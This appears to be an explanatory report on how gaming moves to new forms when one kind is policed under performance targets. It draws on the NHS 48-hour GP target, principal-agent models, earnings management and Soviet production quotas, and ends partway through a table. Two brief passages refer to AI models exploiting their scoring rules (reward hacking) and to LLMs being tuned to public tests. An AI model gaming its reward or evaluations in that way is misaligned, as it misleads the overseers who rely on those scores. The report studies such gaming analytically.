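# Gaming That Shifts Elsewhere When Performance Targets Are Enforced

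## What it means for gaming to shift when a target is policed

Governments and firms often manage people by numerical targets, rewarding or punishing staff according to a result they can count. Staff sometimes respond by improving the count in ways that don't serve the target's purpose, which economists and scholars of public administration call gaming. Managers who notice gaming usually try to stop it. They may succeed, or the same staff may switch to another way of producing the same figure.

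### The 48-hour appointment

In 2000 the British government promised that by 2004 patients in England would be able to see a National Health Service (NHS) family doctor, or general practitioner (GP), within 48 hours. A practice that met the target earned an annual bonus averaging £3,875, according to *The patient will see you now* (Ward, 2005). The health minister John Hutton told Parliament that practices could now offer 86% of patients an appointment within two working days, up from 51% in 1997 (Hansard, 2003).

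Some practices met the 48-hour target in a way the ministry had not asked for. They kept their appointments for people who rang that day or the day before, and told anyone who wanted to come the next week to ring back nearer the time. Because they took no bookings more than 48 hours ahead, they could not show a longer wait. This hurt patients with long-term conditions, who needed regular visits, and people who had to arrange time off work. In April 2005 Diana Church, a member of a BBC television audience, complained about the practice to the prime minister, Tony Blair. The news report *Blair tackled on 48 hour target* recounts that he replied, "That is news to me," and agreed that it was absurd.

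The *measure* here is the share of patients whom practices can offer an appointment within two working days. The *target* is 100%. The *purpose* is for people who need a doctor to see one soon, at a time they can use. In 2003 the health secretary, John Reid, had said he wanted patients to have both quick appointments and pre-booked ones. *Gaming* means improving the measured result in ways that do not serve the purpose, or that harm it. A *target regime* is the whole arrangement of goal, monitoring and consequences.

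Definitions of gaming vary in how much bad faith they require. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, speak of "reactive subversion", while Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, require that the agent exploit the scheme out of self-interest. The doctors would have disputed both descriptions. Their union, the British Medical Association, pointed out that a practice has limited hours, so each appointment it holds back for today's callers is one it cannot offer for next week. A practice short of doctors might hold appointments back without any wish to cheat. This report defines gaming by what happens to the target's purpose, so the definition covers well-meaning practices as well as cynical ones.

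### The forms that gaming takes

*Misreporting* changes the record but not the work. For example, a police department judged by the share of crimes it solves declines to write down complaints it has little hope of solving. *Output distortion* changes the work itself to favour what is measured, as when a GP practice stops offering advance booking to free up same-day appointments. Ederer and colleagues list distortion of timing as a separate form, in which an employee brings forward or delays work to catch a temporarily high reward. This report counts it as output distortion because it changes the work.

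Two further terms describe patterns in the results that either misreporting or output distortion can produce. A *threshold effect* is a bunching of results just on the passing side of a cut-off. For example, a clinic that could see everyone in one day lets the wait drift to two because two days still meets the target. A *ratchet effect* is holding back because this year's result sets next year's target. Bevan and Hood illustrate it with a saying about Soviet industry, that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

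Bevan and Hood also notice that, in theory, discouraging one of these two forms of gaming can encourage the other. A regulator can discourage bunching at a common cut-off by basing each unit's target on its own past performance, but this gives every unit a reason to hold back. Returning to one cut-off for everybody removes that reason but brings back the bunching.

### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

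The two best-known statements about corrupted measures don't cover gaming that shifts elsewhere when a target is policed. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, presented the earlier one at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Several central banks had begun to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. The relationship had then broken down, most of all for the measure each bank had chosen. Goodhart concluded that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The standard printed source is Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, he calls the statement a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated it in 1997 in the form most people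 know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed Campbell's law, also in the mid-1970s. Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the greater the pressure to falsify it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was supposed to track. Campbell counted these as two laws, and they correspond fairly well to misreporting and output distortion. The police provided an example of each. Officers under pressure to solve crimes made the indicator less accurate by not recording some complaints. They also distorted justice itself by arranging lighter sentences for burglars who confessed to a string of old burglaries, perhaps including some they had not committed.

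Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both lead us to expect that a measure under pressure will go bad, but neither implies that policing the first corruption will produce a second. Someone who accepts both laws can still believe that policing works. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell's law arguably has precedence, and that later writers have stretched Goodhart's so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous. Readers could easily stretch it to cover displacement, in which policing one kind of gaming leads to another. McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation that the monetary relationships failed because financial institutions can easily "devise new types of financial assets". This explains why control of one kind of money fails, but not what banks do after the authorities bring the new assets under control as well, or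 whether the authorities are then better off than when they started. Campbell hoped for outside watchdogs and for indicators that resist corruption, but he did not predict what staff do once a watchdog has caught them.

### Displacement and the displacement ratio

*Policing* here means any step, such as an audit, a rule change or a penalty, that makes one form of gaming harder or less worthwhile. *Displacement* is a rise in one form of gaming caused by the policing of another. The word comes from criminology, where researchers have long asked whether guarding one street sends burglars to the next. Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police departments, says offenders may shift to another time, place, target, method or type of offence. Shifts in method and type of offence have the closest counterparts in gaming. Guerette also describes the opposite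 result, called diffusion of benefits, in which offenders overestimate how far new enforcement reaches and commit fewer crimes even where enforcement has not increased.

The *displacement ratio* measures the shift as the rise in replacement gaming divided by the fall in the policed gaming, with both in the same units. In a hypothetical example from Guerette, police action cuts crime in one area from 200 incidents to 100, and crime in a neighbouring area rises from 100 to 150. The ratio is 50 divided by 100, or 0.5.

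- At zero, nothing moved, and the whole fall in the policed gaming is a gain.
- Between zero and one, some of the gaming moved, but there is less of it in total.
- At exactly one, the policing changed only the form.
- Above one, there is more gaming than before anyone intervened.

The ratio can exceed one without any perversity on the part of staff. Policing leaves the *underlying incentive*, the reward for a good figure, in place. If each use of the replacement improves the figure less than the policed method did, staff who want the same figure have to use it more often. Formal models give conditions under which effort moves at all. A ratio below zero is also possible and means diffusion of benefits.

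The ratio counts acts of gaming but not the harm each one does. If half the gaming moves to a new form that does more than twice the damage per act, policing increases total harm even at a ratio of 0.5. Guerette calls a shift towards greater harm malign displacement and a shift towards lesser harm benign displacement.

Displacement is far from automatic, at least among criminals. Guerette reports a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention. Researchers in those evaluations checked for displacement or diffusion 572 times, and found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. The displacement figure can't safely be applied to managers. Guerette says offenders are most likely to shift when they have a strong motive and know of other opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter who finds the shop guarded can go home, but a manager has to report a figure again next year and knows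 the workplace well. Staff under a target therefore ought to shift their gaming more often than the average offender shifts their crimes, though this is a conjecture that the crime studies cannot test.

### Four things that look like displacement

The official effort to bring back advance booking shows how easily one can see displacement where there may be none. It began at the end of 2004, a few months before Church's question to Blair, when the NHS chief executive, Nigel Crisp, wrote to the local trusts that oversaw GPs, telling them that it was unacceptable for practices to abandon advance booking. Ward reports that, by the health department's count, the share of surgeries that allowed no advance booking fell from 7.7% in December to 3.6% in March and a provisional 2% in April. Then, in September 2005, a survey of 117,000 patients by the Healthcare Commission, the health service's inspectorate,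 found that some 30% could not book more than two days ahead, according to Public Finance's *Too few GPs real cause of appointment chaos* (2005).

These figures could reflect displacement, but they also fit other explanations. Practices ordered to allow advance booking could have opened a few token slots, which would have taken them out of the department's count, and still turned most patients away, but nobody recorded whether they did.

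The gaming may never have stopped, because a practice can change what it tells its trust while its receptionist carries on as before. The trusts' other figures give some reason to suspect this. They reported that about 99% of patients were seen in time, while 12% of patients told the commission that they had been unable to see a GP within the limit. Those 12% did not include people who had chosen to wait, whom The Independent put at a further 13%. The gap does not prove that the returns were false, since being offered an appointment is different from getting one. Goodhart observes that those who set a target may also overlook manipulation they see, so that they can claim success.

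The second form of gaming may also have existed all along, and somebody has only now counted it. Management in Practice reported that the share of surgeries meeting the 48-hour target fell from 80% to 31% in a single year because inspectors had begun to take patients' own answers into account. Access to doctors may not have changed. If the government had also banned one form of gaming that year, the fall would have looked like displacement.

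A general rise in pressure to meet the target can look like a shift in gaming. The average bonus for meeting the target was due to rise to £6,200 in 2006, and a bigger bonus gives practices more reason to game by every route still open to them, whether or not anyone has closed another. A worsening shortage of doctors, which the British Medical Association considered the real cause of the trouble, would have the same effect. In either case, the gaming that appears to replace the policed kind would have increased even without the policing.

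Real improvement is the hardest explanation to rule out when gaming appears to have shifted. Suppose that a practice restores advance booking and starts sending minor complaints to a nurse. If the nurse treats those complaints well, the practice is serving the purpose better, but if some of the patients needed a doctor, it has found another way to game. The number of nurse appointments is the same in both cases. Bevan and Hood make the general point that a central authority which sees only that units have met their targets cannot tell genuine success from neglect of whatever it does not measure, or from doctored data. Telling these apart requires measuring the purpose independently of the target.

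### What a study has to measure

Guerette's standard for crime carries over with little change. A researcher needs counts of both behaviours, the policed one and the suspected replacement. The counts must come from before and after the policing. And there must be a comparison group, under the same target and the same general pressures, which the policing did not reach. With $P$ for the policed gaming, $R$ for the replacement, and $\Delta$ for the change from before to after, the ratio becomes

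$$\text{displacement ratio} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{policed group}} - \Delta R_{\text{comparison group}}}{\Delta P_{\text{comparison group}} - \Delta P_{\text{policed group}}}$$

In the example above, the policed gaming fell from 200 to 100 and the replacement rose from 100 to 150, which gives a ratio of 0.5 without a comparison group. If the first fell by 20 in a comparison group and the second rose by 20, policing accounts for a fall of 80 and a rise of 30, so the ratio is 0.375. If the policed gaming fell no faster than it did in the comparison group, policing accounts for none of the fall, so the ratio can't be calculated and there is no displacement to look for.

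Criminologists use a formula similar to this one, called the weighted displacement quotient. It divides each count by the comparison area's count before taking differences, and its signs are reversed, so a negative number means displacement. Guerette applies it to a neighbourhood in Lancashire where crime fell from 207 incidents to 110. Crime also fell in the surrounding streets, from 178 to 157, while it rose in the comparison area from 308 to 318. Guerette reports a quotient of 0.411, but the counts give about 0.26. Both values are positive, which means the benefit spread to the surrounding streets.

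The hardest requirement to meet is counting the new form of gaming that replaces the old one. Guerette warns that offenders may move to places or offences for which no data exist, which would lead studies to undercount displacement. The problem is probably worse with gaming, because a sensible manager would choose a form that nobody counts. Timing also matters, since staff may need months to find a new method. The 48-hour episode meets almost none of the requirements. The department counted practices and the commission counted patients, but nobody counted token slots, and Crisp's letter went to the trusts generally, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

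Very little of the evidence on displacement under targets meets the full standard. Economic models show when a shift should happen but provide no observations of one. Accounts from Soviet managers and archives describe many forms of gaming in detail, but the plan covered all of industry, so there is almost no comparison group. Histories of repeated rule changes give the order of events, which is weak evidence of cause. Hospital and school records allow better comparisons, but they mostly capture the introduction of a target and only sometimes the policing of a particular form of gaming. Studies of enforcement that counted both the policed behaviour and its replacement come closest, but many of them concern people who are not staff working to a target. In research on reward hacking, where AI models exploit their scoring rules, an experimenter can train the same model with and without a penalty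 and compare the two. This gives a nearly ideal comparison, but a trained model may not have enough in common with a manager for the result to apply to both.

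## Why closing one route can push effort into another

Economists study incentives with models of a *principal*, who sets the rewards, and an *agent*, who does the work and knows more about it. Most early models gave the agent a single task, so effort could not shift to another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) modeled an agent with several tasks, and later models of gaming build on it.

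### One agent, several tasks

One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills, which the test measures, and effort $t_2$ into higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The school pays a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha_1$ for each unit of measured result. Scores depend partly on luck, so a teacher who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it. The two efforts have a cost $C$ to the teacher and a benefit $B$ to the school, which the school cannot observe directly.

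The teacher adds effort on basic skills until the burden of one more unit equals the reward for it. Whether a higher reward rate harms the teaching of higher-order thinking depends on how teaching one affects the burden of teaching the other. If both draw on the same hours, more work on basic skills makes teaching higher-order thinking more burdensome, and the teacher cuts back on it because it earns no reward. If the two burdens are independent, the teacher's effort on higher-order thinking doesn't change. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, that effort increases too.

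A sensible school takes this into account when it sets the rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate as

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the school gains from one more unit of each kind of effort. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, while $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are how fast each task's marginal cost rises with its own effort. The denominator allows for risk, where $r$ is the teacher's aversion to it and $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the scores. In the numerator, the fraction $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the higher-order teaching lost for each extra unit of basic-skills teaching, and the value of that loss is subtracted from the gain. If the loss exceeds the gain, the formula gives a negative rate. Because a teacher could respond to a negative rate by lowering scores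 on purpose, the school would do best to pay nothing for scores, even if the test measured basic skills perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more extreme example, in which a builder renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful. They assume that a careless job is worthless to the owner, that the burden of the work on the builder depends only on total time worked, and that the builder enjoys working up to a point and so does some work without a bonus. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then leads the builder to neglect care entirely. The owner therefore does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

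The result doesn't hold if any of those assumptions is false. Commercial buyers can specify and inspect quality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why completion bonuses are common in commercial construction and rare in home remodelling. An employer can sometimes give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. And a fixed fee doesn't work for a builder who makes no effort without a bonus.

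All this concerns rewards, whereas policing works by deterrence. Holmstrom and Milgrom connect the two by pointing out that an employer can encourage a task either by paying for it or by making competing tasks less rewarding. Policing misreporting makes it less rewarding, which encourages everything that competes with it, including honest work and any other form of gaming.

### A manager with a gap to close

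Suppose a hospital manager is ten patients a week short of a waiting-time target. She has three ways to close the gap. She can falsify the waiting times of $x$ patients, which is misreporting. She can treat $y$ quick cases ahead of urgent ones, which is output distortion. Or she can run extra clinics for $e$ patients, which is the honest way. Each method gets harder the more she uses it, since she takes the easiest cases first, and extra clinics get harder fastest. Her total cost, in effort, money and risk of disgrace, is

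$$\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + e^2, \qquad \text{with } x + y + e = 10.$$

When her total cost is lowest, the last patient under each method adds the same cost, because otherwise she could reduce the total by moving a patient from one method to another. The marginal costs are $x$, $y$ and $2e$. Setting them equal gives $x = 4$, $y = 4$ and $e = 2$, at a total cost of 20.

Now auditors start checking the records, which quadruples the marginal cost of falsification to $4x$. The cheapest mix then has $4x = y = 2e$, so the manager falsifies about 1.4 waiting times, moves 5.7 quick cases forward and treats 2.9 patients in extra clinics. Falsification has fallen by 2.6 and queue-jumping has risen by 1.7, a displacement ratio of two thirds, with honest work making up the other third.

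The audit cuts total gaming from 8 to 7.1, a small improvement if the two kinds of gaming are equally harmful. But queue-jumping may be worse, because a false waiting time misleads the ministry, while moving a quick case forward makes a sicker patient wait longer. If each queue-jump does twice the harm of a false record, the audit raises total harm from $4 + 2 \times 4 = 12$ to about 12.9.

Stricter auditing would make this worse. If the auditors made falsification impossible, the manager would move 6.7 quick cases forward and treat 3.3 patients in extra clinics, and harm would rise to 13.3. The ratio stays at two thirds however strict the audit, because queue-jumping always costs her half as much at the margin as the same number of extra clinic places, and she therefore uses it twice as much. In general, if the marginal cost of the replacement gaming is $by$ and that of honest work is $ce$,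 the displacement ratio is

$$\frac{c}{b + c}.$$

Here $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 2. The ratio is close to one when honest improvement is nearly impossible and close to zero when it is easy. A ministry could therefore lower the ratio without more auditing, by hiring doctors and making extra clinics easier to run. Policing increases harm when the replacement is more than $(b+c)/c$ times as harmful as the policed gaming, which is 1.5 times in this example.

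It could also police both kinds of gaming. If queue-jumping also became four times as burdensome, the manager would falsify 2.5 records, move 2.5 quick cases forward and treat 5 patients in extra clinics. Total gaming would be 5, and honest work would have more than doubled. But the burden of meeting the target would rise from 20 to 50, so she might choose to miss it if she were free to.

If a replacement does little to improve the figure, the ratio exceeds one only when honest work is also expensive. For example, if moving one quick case forward closes only half a unit of the gap, and extra clinics cost $5e^2$ instead of $e^2$, the ratio is about 1.4.

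### When nothing moves

Much of this shift happens because the gap is fixed. Suppose instead that the ministry sets no target and pays the manager 4 for every patient she adds to the figure. She uses each method until its marginal cost reaches 4, so she starts from the same mix of 4, 4 and 2. When the audit quadruples the cost of falsification, she cuts falsification from 4 to 1. She has no reason to change anything else, since another queue-jump costs the same as before and still earns 4. Displacement is zero, total gaming falls from 8 to 5, and the reported figure falls from 10 to 7.

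Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke, two economists who have studied performance measures in American job training, use a simple model of gaming in their chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues. An agent in the model puts effort $m/c$ into each task, where $m$ is how much a unit of effort adds to the measured result and $c$ is how fast the cost of effort rises. The effort put into one task doesn't depend on any other task, so policing one form of gaming doesn't change the others. Treating the costs as separate is convenient for classifying bad responses to a measure, which was Courty and Marschke's aim, but it is a doubtful assumption about a busy workplace.

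Competition for the manager's time is enough to bring displacement back, even without a target. Suppose that doctoring records and reshuffling the queue both take up her evenings, so that more of either makes the other more tiresome. This adds a term $\tfrac{1}{2}xy$ to her cost. At a payment of 6 per patient, she again falsifies 4 records and moves 4 quick cases forward. After the audit quadruples the cost term for falsification, she falsifies 0.8 and moves 5.6 forward, so queue-jumping rises by half as much as falsification falls. This ratio of 0.5 is the fraction $C_{12}/C_{22}$ from Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. It reaches one when her cost depends only on the total time she spends on the two tasks, which is what they assume about the builder.

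Closing one route can also reduce the use of another. A manager who already keeps false records may find it easier to hide queue-jumping in them. Policing the records would then reduce both falsification and queue-jumping, and the ratio would be negative.

### A target the manager can miss

Few targets are absolute requirements or simple payments per unit. A manager can usually miss the target and accept the penalty, and how much gaming shifts depends on the form of that penalty.

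If the manager pays a penalty for each patient she is short of the target, she closes the gap until the next patient would cost her more than the penalty. Before the audit, the last patient cost her 4 by any method, so a penalty of 5 was enough to make her meet the target in full. After the audit, meeting it in full would raise that cost to 5.7. She therefore stops when the cost reaches 5, leaving 1.25 patients of the gap unclosed, and shifts less of her gaming than she would if she had to meet the target in full.

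The result is different if she faces a single penalty for missing the target by any amount. Meeting the target cost her 20 before the audit and would cost her about 28.6 after it, so with a penalty of 25 she used to meet the target and now gives up. Because she gains nothing from getting nearer, she stops gaming the target by falsifying and moving quick cases forward, but she also cancels the extra clinics, which were honest work.

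| What the manager faces | Records falsified | Quick cases moved forward | Patients in extra clinics | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the schemes below, before the audit | 4 | 4 | 2 | none |
| A target she must meet | 1.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 0.67 |
| A penalty of 5 for each patient short | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| A payment of 4 for each patient, no target | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A single penalty of 25 for missing the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

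A researcher who counted only gaming would judge the audit in the last row very successful. Giving up may also be temporary. Courty and Marschke describe a job-training centre that cannot reach its employment standard this year. Its best strategy is to "take a bath" by recording all its unemployed trainees now, so that they can't count against it next year. Some of the gaming has then moved to another year, and a study of the current year would miss it.

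### Tighter accounting standards

Managers can similarly change either a company's accounts or the work itself. *Earnings Management, Conservatism, and Earnings Quality* (Ewert and Wagenhofer, 2011) distinguishes accounting earnings management, in which a manager chooses how the books present a transaction that has already taken place, from real earnings management, in which the manager alters the transactions themselves. Cutting research to lift this year's profit is an example of the latter. Accounting choices usually reverse in later years, but real earnings management usually costs the firm cash that it never gets back. Accounting standards often cannot prevent it, because they provide no way to tell an ordinary decision to spend less from one made to improve the figures.

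Ewert and Wagenhofer modelled the effect of tighter accounting standards in 2005. In their model, a manager cares about the share price, which rational investors set after reading the earnings report. Investors know that managers inflate earnings but not how strongly this one wants to, so they discount the report. Tighter standards make accounting manipulation harder and reduce it. The report becomes more informative, so investors respond more strongly to each unit of reported profit. Real manipulation then raises the share price by more, and the manager does more of it.

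The shift comes from a rise in the reward per unit, and doesn't require a fixed target or competition for the manager's time. In the hospital example, if the ministry trusted audited figures more and raised its payment from 4 to 5 per patient, the manager would cut falsification from 4 to 1.25 and increase queue-jumping from 4 to 5, even though the two costs are separate. A successful audit can therefore cause displacement by making the figure more believable.

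The mechanism depends on investors not knowing exactly how much each manager wants to inflate earnings. If they knew, they could subtract the inflation, so tighter standards would not change how much they trusted the report, and real manipulation would not change either. Real manipulation would also stay the same if a contract fixed the reward per unit of profit in advance, at least while the costs of the two kinds of manipulation were separate.

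Many managers do have such contracts. Krapp, Schultze and Weiler, in *Real versus accounting earnings management*, point out that the 2005 model left out managers' pay, and they get the same shift by another path. Their manager can invest in something that pays off only next year, and can book a share of the benefit this year. With pay rates $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on the two years' profits, an investment return $\theta$, a discount factor $\delta$ for how much the manager values next year's income, and $\lambda$ for the strictness of the rules, the manager invests

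$$I = \frac{\lambda\,\delta\beta_2\theta}{\lambda - (\beta_1 - \delta\beta_2)^2}.$$

As $\lambda$ rises with pay rates unchanged, investment falls towards $\delta\beta_2\theta$, the level an impatient manager would choose if they could not book the benefit early. Discretion over the books gave the manager a reason to invest, and strict rules remove it. Krapp and colleagues report that the effect still occurs when the contract also rewards a forward-looking measure such as customer satisfaction. It disappears if $\beta_1$ equals $\delta\beta_2$, because a manager who gains as much from next year's profit as from this year's has no motive to book profit early.

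Both models imply that some room for manipulation may be worth tolerating. A later paper by Ewert and Wagenhofer, *Effects of Increasing Enforcement on Firm Value and Financial Reporting Quality*, adds an auditor who responds strategically and an official enforcement body. In its model, both the firm's value and the quality of its reports can decline once enforcement becomes too strong, even if enforcement itself is free. None of these models shows how large the effects are in real companies, but studies of firms before and after the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting, provide some evidence.

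### A designer who finds out late

The discussion so far has assumed that the principal knows every method the agent might use. Marschke and Courty dropped this assumption after watching the US Department of Labor repeatedly revise its measures for job-training centres. Their *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems* (2002) models a principal who must choose a measure without knowing whether it will encourage the right behaviour. The principal learns this only from the agents' responses, and then uses them to adjust the scheme.

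Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, explain why the principal knows so little. Local managers run the programme every day and learn which decisions move the figures, while the people who design the measures work far from the centres. A designer picks a measure that has tracked the goal well and attaches a reward to it. The managers find ways to raise the figure, the designer eventually notices and changes the measure, and the managers start to study the new one. Displacement happens here because the change that closes the old route also opens a new one, so this explanation does not need to assume shared time or a fixed gap.

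The model predicts that the correlation between a measure and the true goal should change once the measure is rewarded. Courty and Marschke (2008) use this prediction in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* to detect gaming that nobody can see directly. Before a placement rate is rewarded, centres with high rates are mostly those that train people well. Afterwards, some centres have high rates because they count placements on a day that makes them look good, so the rate becomes a poorer guide to the quality of training.

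The test can miss gaming that everyone does equally. If every centre inflates its rate by ten points, the correlation with good training doesn't change. A fall in the correlation also shows only that a measure became distorted when rewards arrived, not whether stopping an earlier form of gaming caused the distortion. In the model, gaming shrinks from round to round if each new measure has fewer weaknesses than the last, or if designers learn faster than managers.

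Agents also have to learn how to game a measure, and a principal can take advantage of this. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) models a worker who has two tasks and a firm whose measure is more sensitive to one of them. At first nobody knows which. A worker who neglects a task and gets away with it learns where the measure is weak, and can then neglect that task more safely. But this knowledge no longer helps once the firm adopts a different measure.

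The firm's best policy depends on how much the firm and the worker value their future together. If they value it highly, the promise of later bonuses deters the worker from gaming the measure, and the firm never needs to replace it. In a middle range, the firm should replace the measure at random, with the same probability each period, as long as replacement is not too expensive. The threat alone removes most of the gain from experimenting to find the measure's weaknesses, and the worker does both tasks throughout. If workers mainly learn those weaknesses through ordinary experience, it can be better to keep the measure for a fixed time and then replace it. Li and colleagues suggest that the Labor Department's habit of waiting for evidence of gaming suits this last case.

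These results considerably modify Courty and Marschke's account, because a principal who acts before the gaming starts may never enter the cycle. But they depend on the assumption that each new measure's weakness is unrelated to the old one's. If a department replaces one employment rate with another recorded a few months later, the new measure may share much of the old weakness.

### Keeping the scoring rule vague

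A principal might also avoid the cycle by keeping agents from knowing exactly what counts. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, arguing that candidates who cannot predict the questions must study everything. Bevan and Hood made the same case for English hospitals, and Ederer and colleagues worked out when the argument holds.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent has two tasks, and the principal wants a balance between them. One task is easier for the agent, but only the agent knows which. Under an open scheme that pays a known rate for each task, the agent leans too far towards the easy one. Ederer and colleagues prove that no open scheme of this kind can get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even if the principal offers a menu of contracts and lets each agent choose.

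Under the vague scheme, the principal announces two sets of rates, one favouring each task, and says that a coin toss will decide between them after the work is done. Suppose the rates are 3 for one task and 1 for the other, or the reverse. An agent who puts ten units of effort into a single task will earn either 30 or 10, while one who splits the effort evenly will earn 20 either way. The average is 20 in both cases, so an agent who dislikes risk has a reason to split the effort, which grows stronger as the two rates move further apart.

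Uncertainty has a price, because an agent who still leans towards the easy task bears some of the risk and wants higher pay for it. For every vague scheme, there is an open one that produces the same total effort with less risk. Vagueness is therefore worth its price only if balance matters enough. Ederer and colleagues show that an open scheme is better if any one of three things is true:

- the agent has no private knowledge of which task is easier;
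- the agent minds risk too little for the coin toss to produce work on both tasks;
- the principal has no great need for the two tasks to go together.

They also find that the coin toss beats every open scheme in any of three cases: the agent only slightly prefers one task; the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise; or the noise in the two measures is small or highly correlated, so that the agent gains little from spreading the risk of bad luck in measurement. In their calculations, vagueness becomes less attractive to the principal as the agent's preference for the easy task grows, because an agent with a strong preference will gamble on that task anyway. Truong, Wang and colleagues have proposed a version for companies that build large language models and tune them to public tests. Evaluators would draw their tests at random and keep them private, to encourage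 developers to train for a broader range of useful tasks.

This result applies to displacement most naturally in auditing. A manager who doesn't know whether the auditors will check the records or the order of the queue cannot simply shift her gaming to whichever one goes unchecked. But she can spread it across both, as the agent in Ederer and colleagues' model spreads effort across tasks. Spreading helps the principal when both tasks are valuable work, but not when both are ways to cheat. Vague weights do even less against a manager who can falsify every figure that might count, because she is protected whichever weights are used.

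## Soviet production quotas in interviews and archives

A Soviet factory director was in much the same position as the hospital manager who is short of a target. The plan was compulsory, the director's bonus depended on fulfilling 100% of it, and there were ways to do that besides making more goods. Soviet governments spent decades trying to block those other ways by changing how they measured output and occasionally sending managers to prison. If policing one form of gaming usually leads to another, the Soviet record should contain many examples.

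### The plan and the cost of missing it

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set general priorities, and planners turned them into production quotas for each ministry and region. Ministries and local authorities then divided the quotas among factories and farms. According to Markevich and Gregory, most of the detailed planning happened out of public view, in the branch departments of the state planning committee, the ministries and the enterprises. A factory's quota was usually a value in rubles at fixed prices, but for food and timber it was a weight or a volume.

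*Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), by the American economist Joseph Berliner, reports that a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. Other managers shared in the rewards, so a director who missed the plan let down the whole team, and repeated failure could do lasting damage to a career. The bonus worked much like the single penalty in the hospital example. A director slightly short of the plan had a strong reason to make up the last few per cent by some means, while one who was far short had to choose between a large deception and giving up.

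### What émigrés told interviewers

Berliner spent seven months in Germany among former Soviet citizens displaced by the war, working on a Harvard project under a US Air Force contract. They described factories of the 1930s and 1940s where directors hoarded materials, labour and spare capacity to get through bad months. The directors had to hide these reserves from planners, who would have put them to use. Directors also rushed production at the end of each plan period, made goods that were easy to produce rather than those customers needed, and sent out agents to obtain supplies through personal connections.

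Directors also misreported output. Berliner's respondents said that factories frequently "prolonged" the day or the month, counting output from the start of the next period towards the current one. Inventing output altogether was "a great crime and was rarely risked". A factory that borrows from the next month has to produce more than its plan later to catch up. If it instead makes 95% of its quota every month, it has to borrow 5% of a month's quota in the first month, 10% in the second and 60% by the twelfth.

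The economic historian Mark Harrison reviews later interview projects in *Forging Success* (2010) and finds a similar view. Stephen Shenfield and Philip Hanson interviewed former statistical staff in the 1980s and concluded that false reporting was widespread but generally small. Nearly everyone Susan Linz interviewed, except the accountants, knew about falsified reports.

This testimony is limited because, as Harrison points out, the Soviet authorities let only low-level staff emigrate and many respondents knew of events second-hand. It also provides little evidence about displacement. The émigrés described methods that existed side by side, and a director who used three of them in the same year may have adopted all three for reasons other than inspectors closing off another method.

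### From weight to net output

In a popular story about Soviet planning, changing a factory's target only changes how the factory games it. *Did a Soviet nail factory produce useless nails to improve metrics?*, a question on a website for checking doubtful claims, opens with a version in which Moscow sets a nail factory's quota by number and the factory makes hundreds of thousands of tiny, useless nails. Moscow then sets the quota by weight, and the factory makes nails that weigh a pound each. The satirical magazine *Krokodil* printed a cartoon of a single giant nail, in which a worker asks who needs such a nail and the manager replies that what matters is that they have fulfilled the plan.

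The cartoon is satire, but part of its story has better support. The British economist Alec Nove wrote in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977) that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick for this sort of reason, which supports the claim that a quota by weight produces heavy goods. His example doesn't show a factory switching from one useless product to another after planners changed the measure, which is the part of the story about displacement.

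Economists call the measure by which superiors judge an enterprise its success indicator. *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (Nove, 1958) is the standard early treatment. Soviet planners used several indicators over the years, but they used weight, number and gross value at the same time for different goods, so the first three rows below are not a strict sequence. The last column gives the gaming that each measure encourages, which is easier to establish than how much of it took place.

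| Success indicator | Problem it addressed | Gaming it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | Factories need a simple count of output | Small or flimsy goods |
| Weight | A count gives no credit for size | Goods heavier than anyone needs |
| Gross value in rubles | Planners cannot add up unlike goods by weight or number | Costly materials, and "new" products at higher prices |
| Sales and profit, from 1965 | Factories made goods that nobody bought, and wasted materials | Dropping useful goods that earn little at fixed prices |
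| Net output, from 1979 | Gross value gave factories credit for other factories' work | Keeping work labour-intensive |

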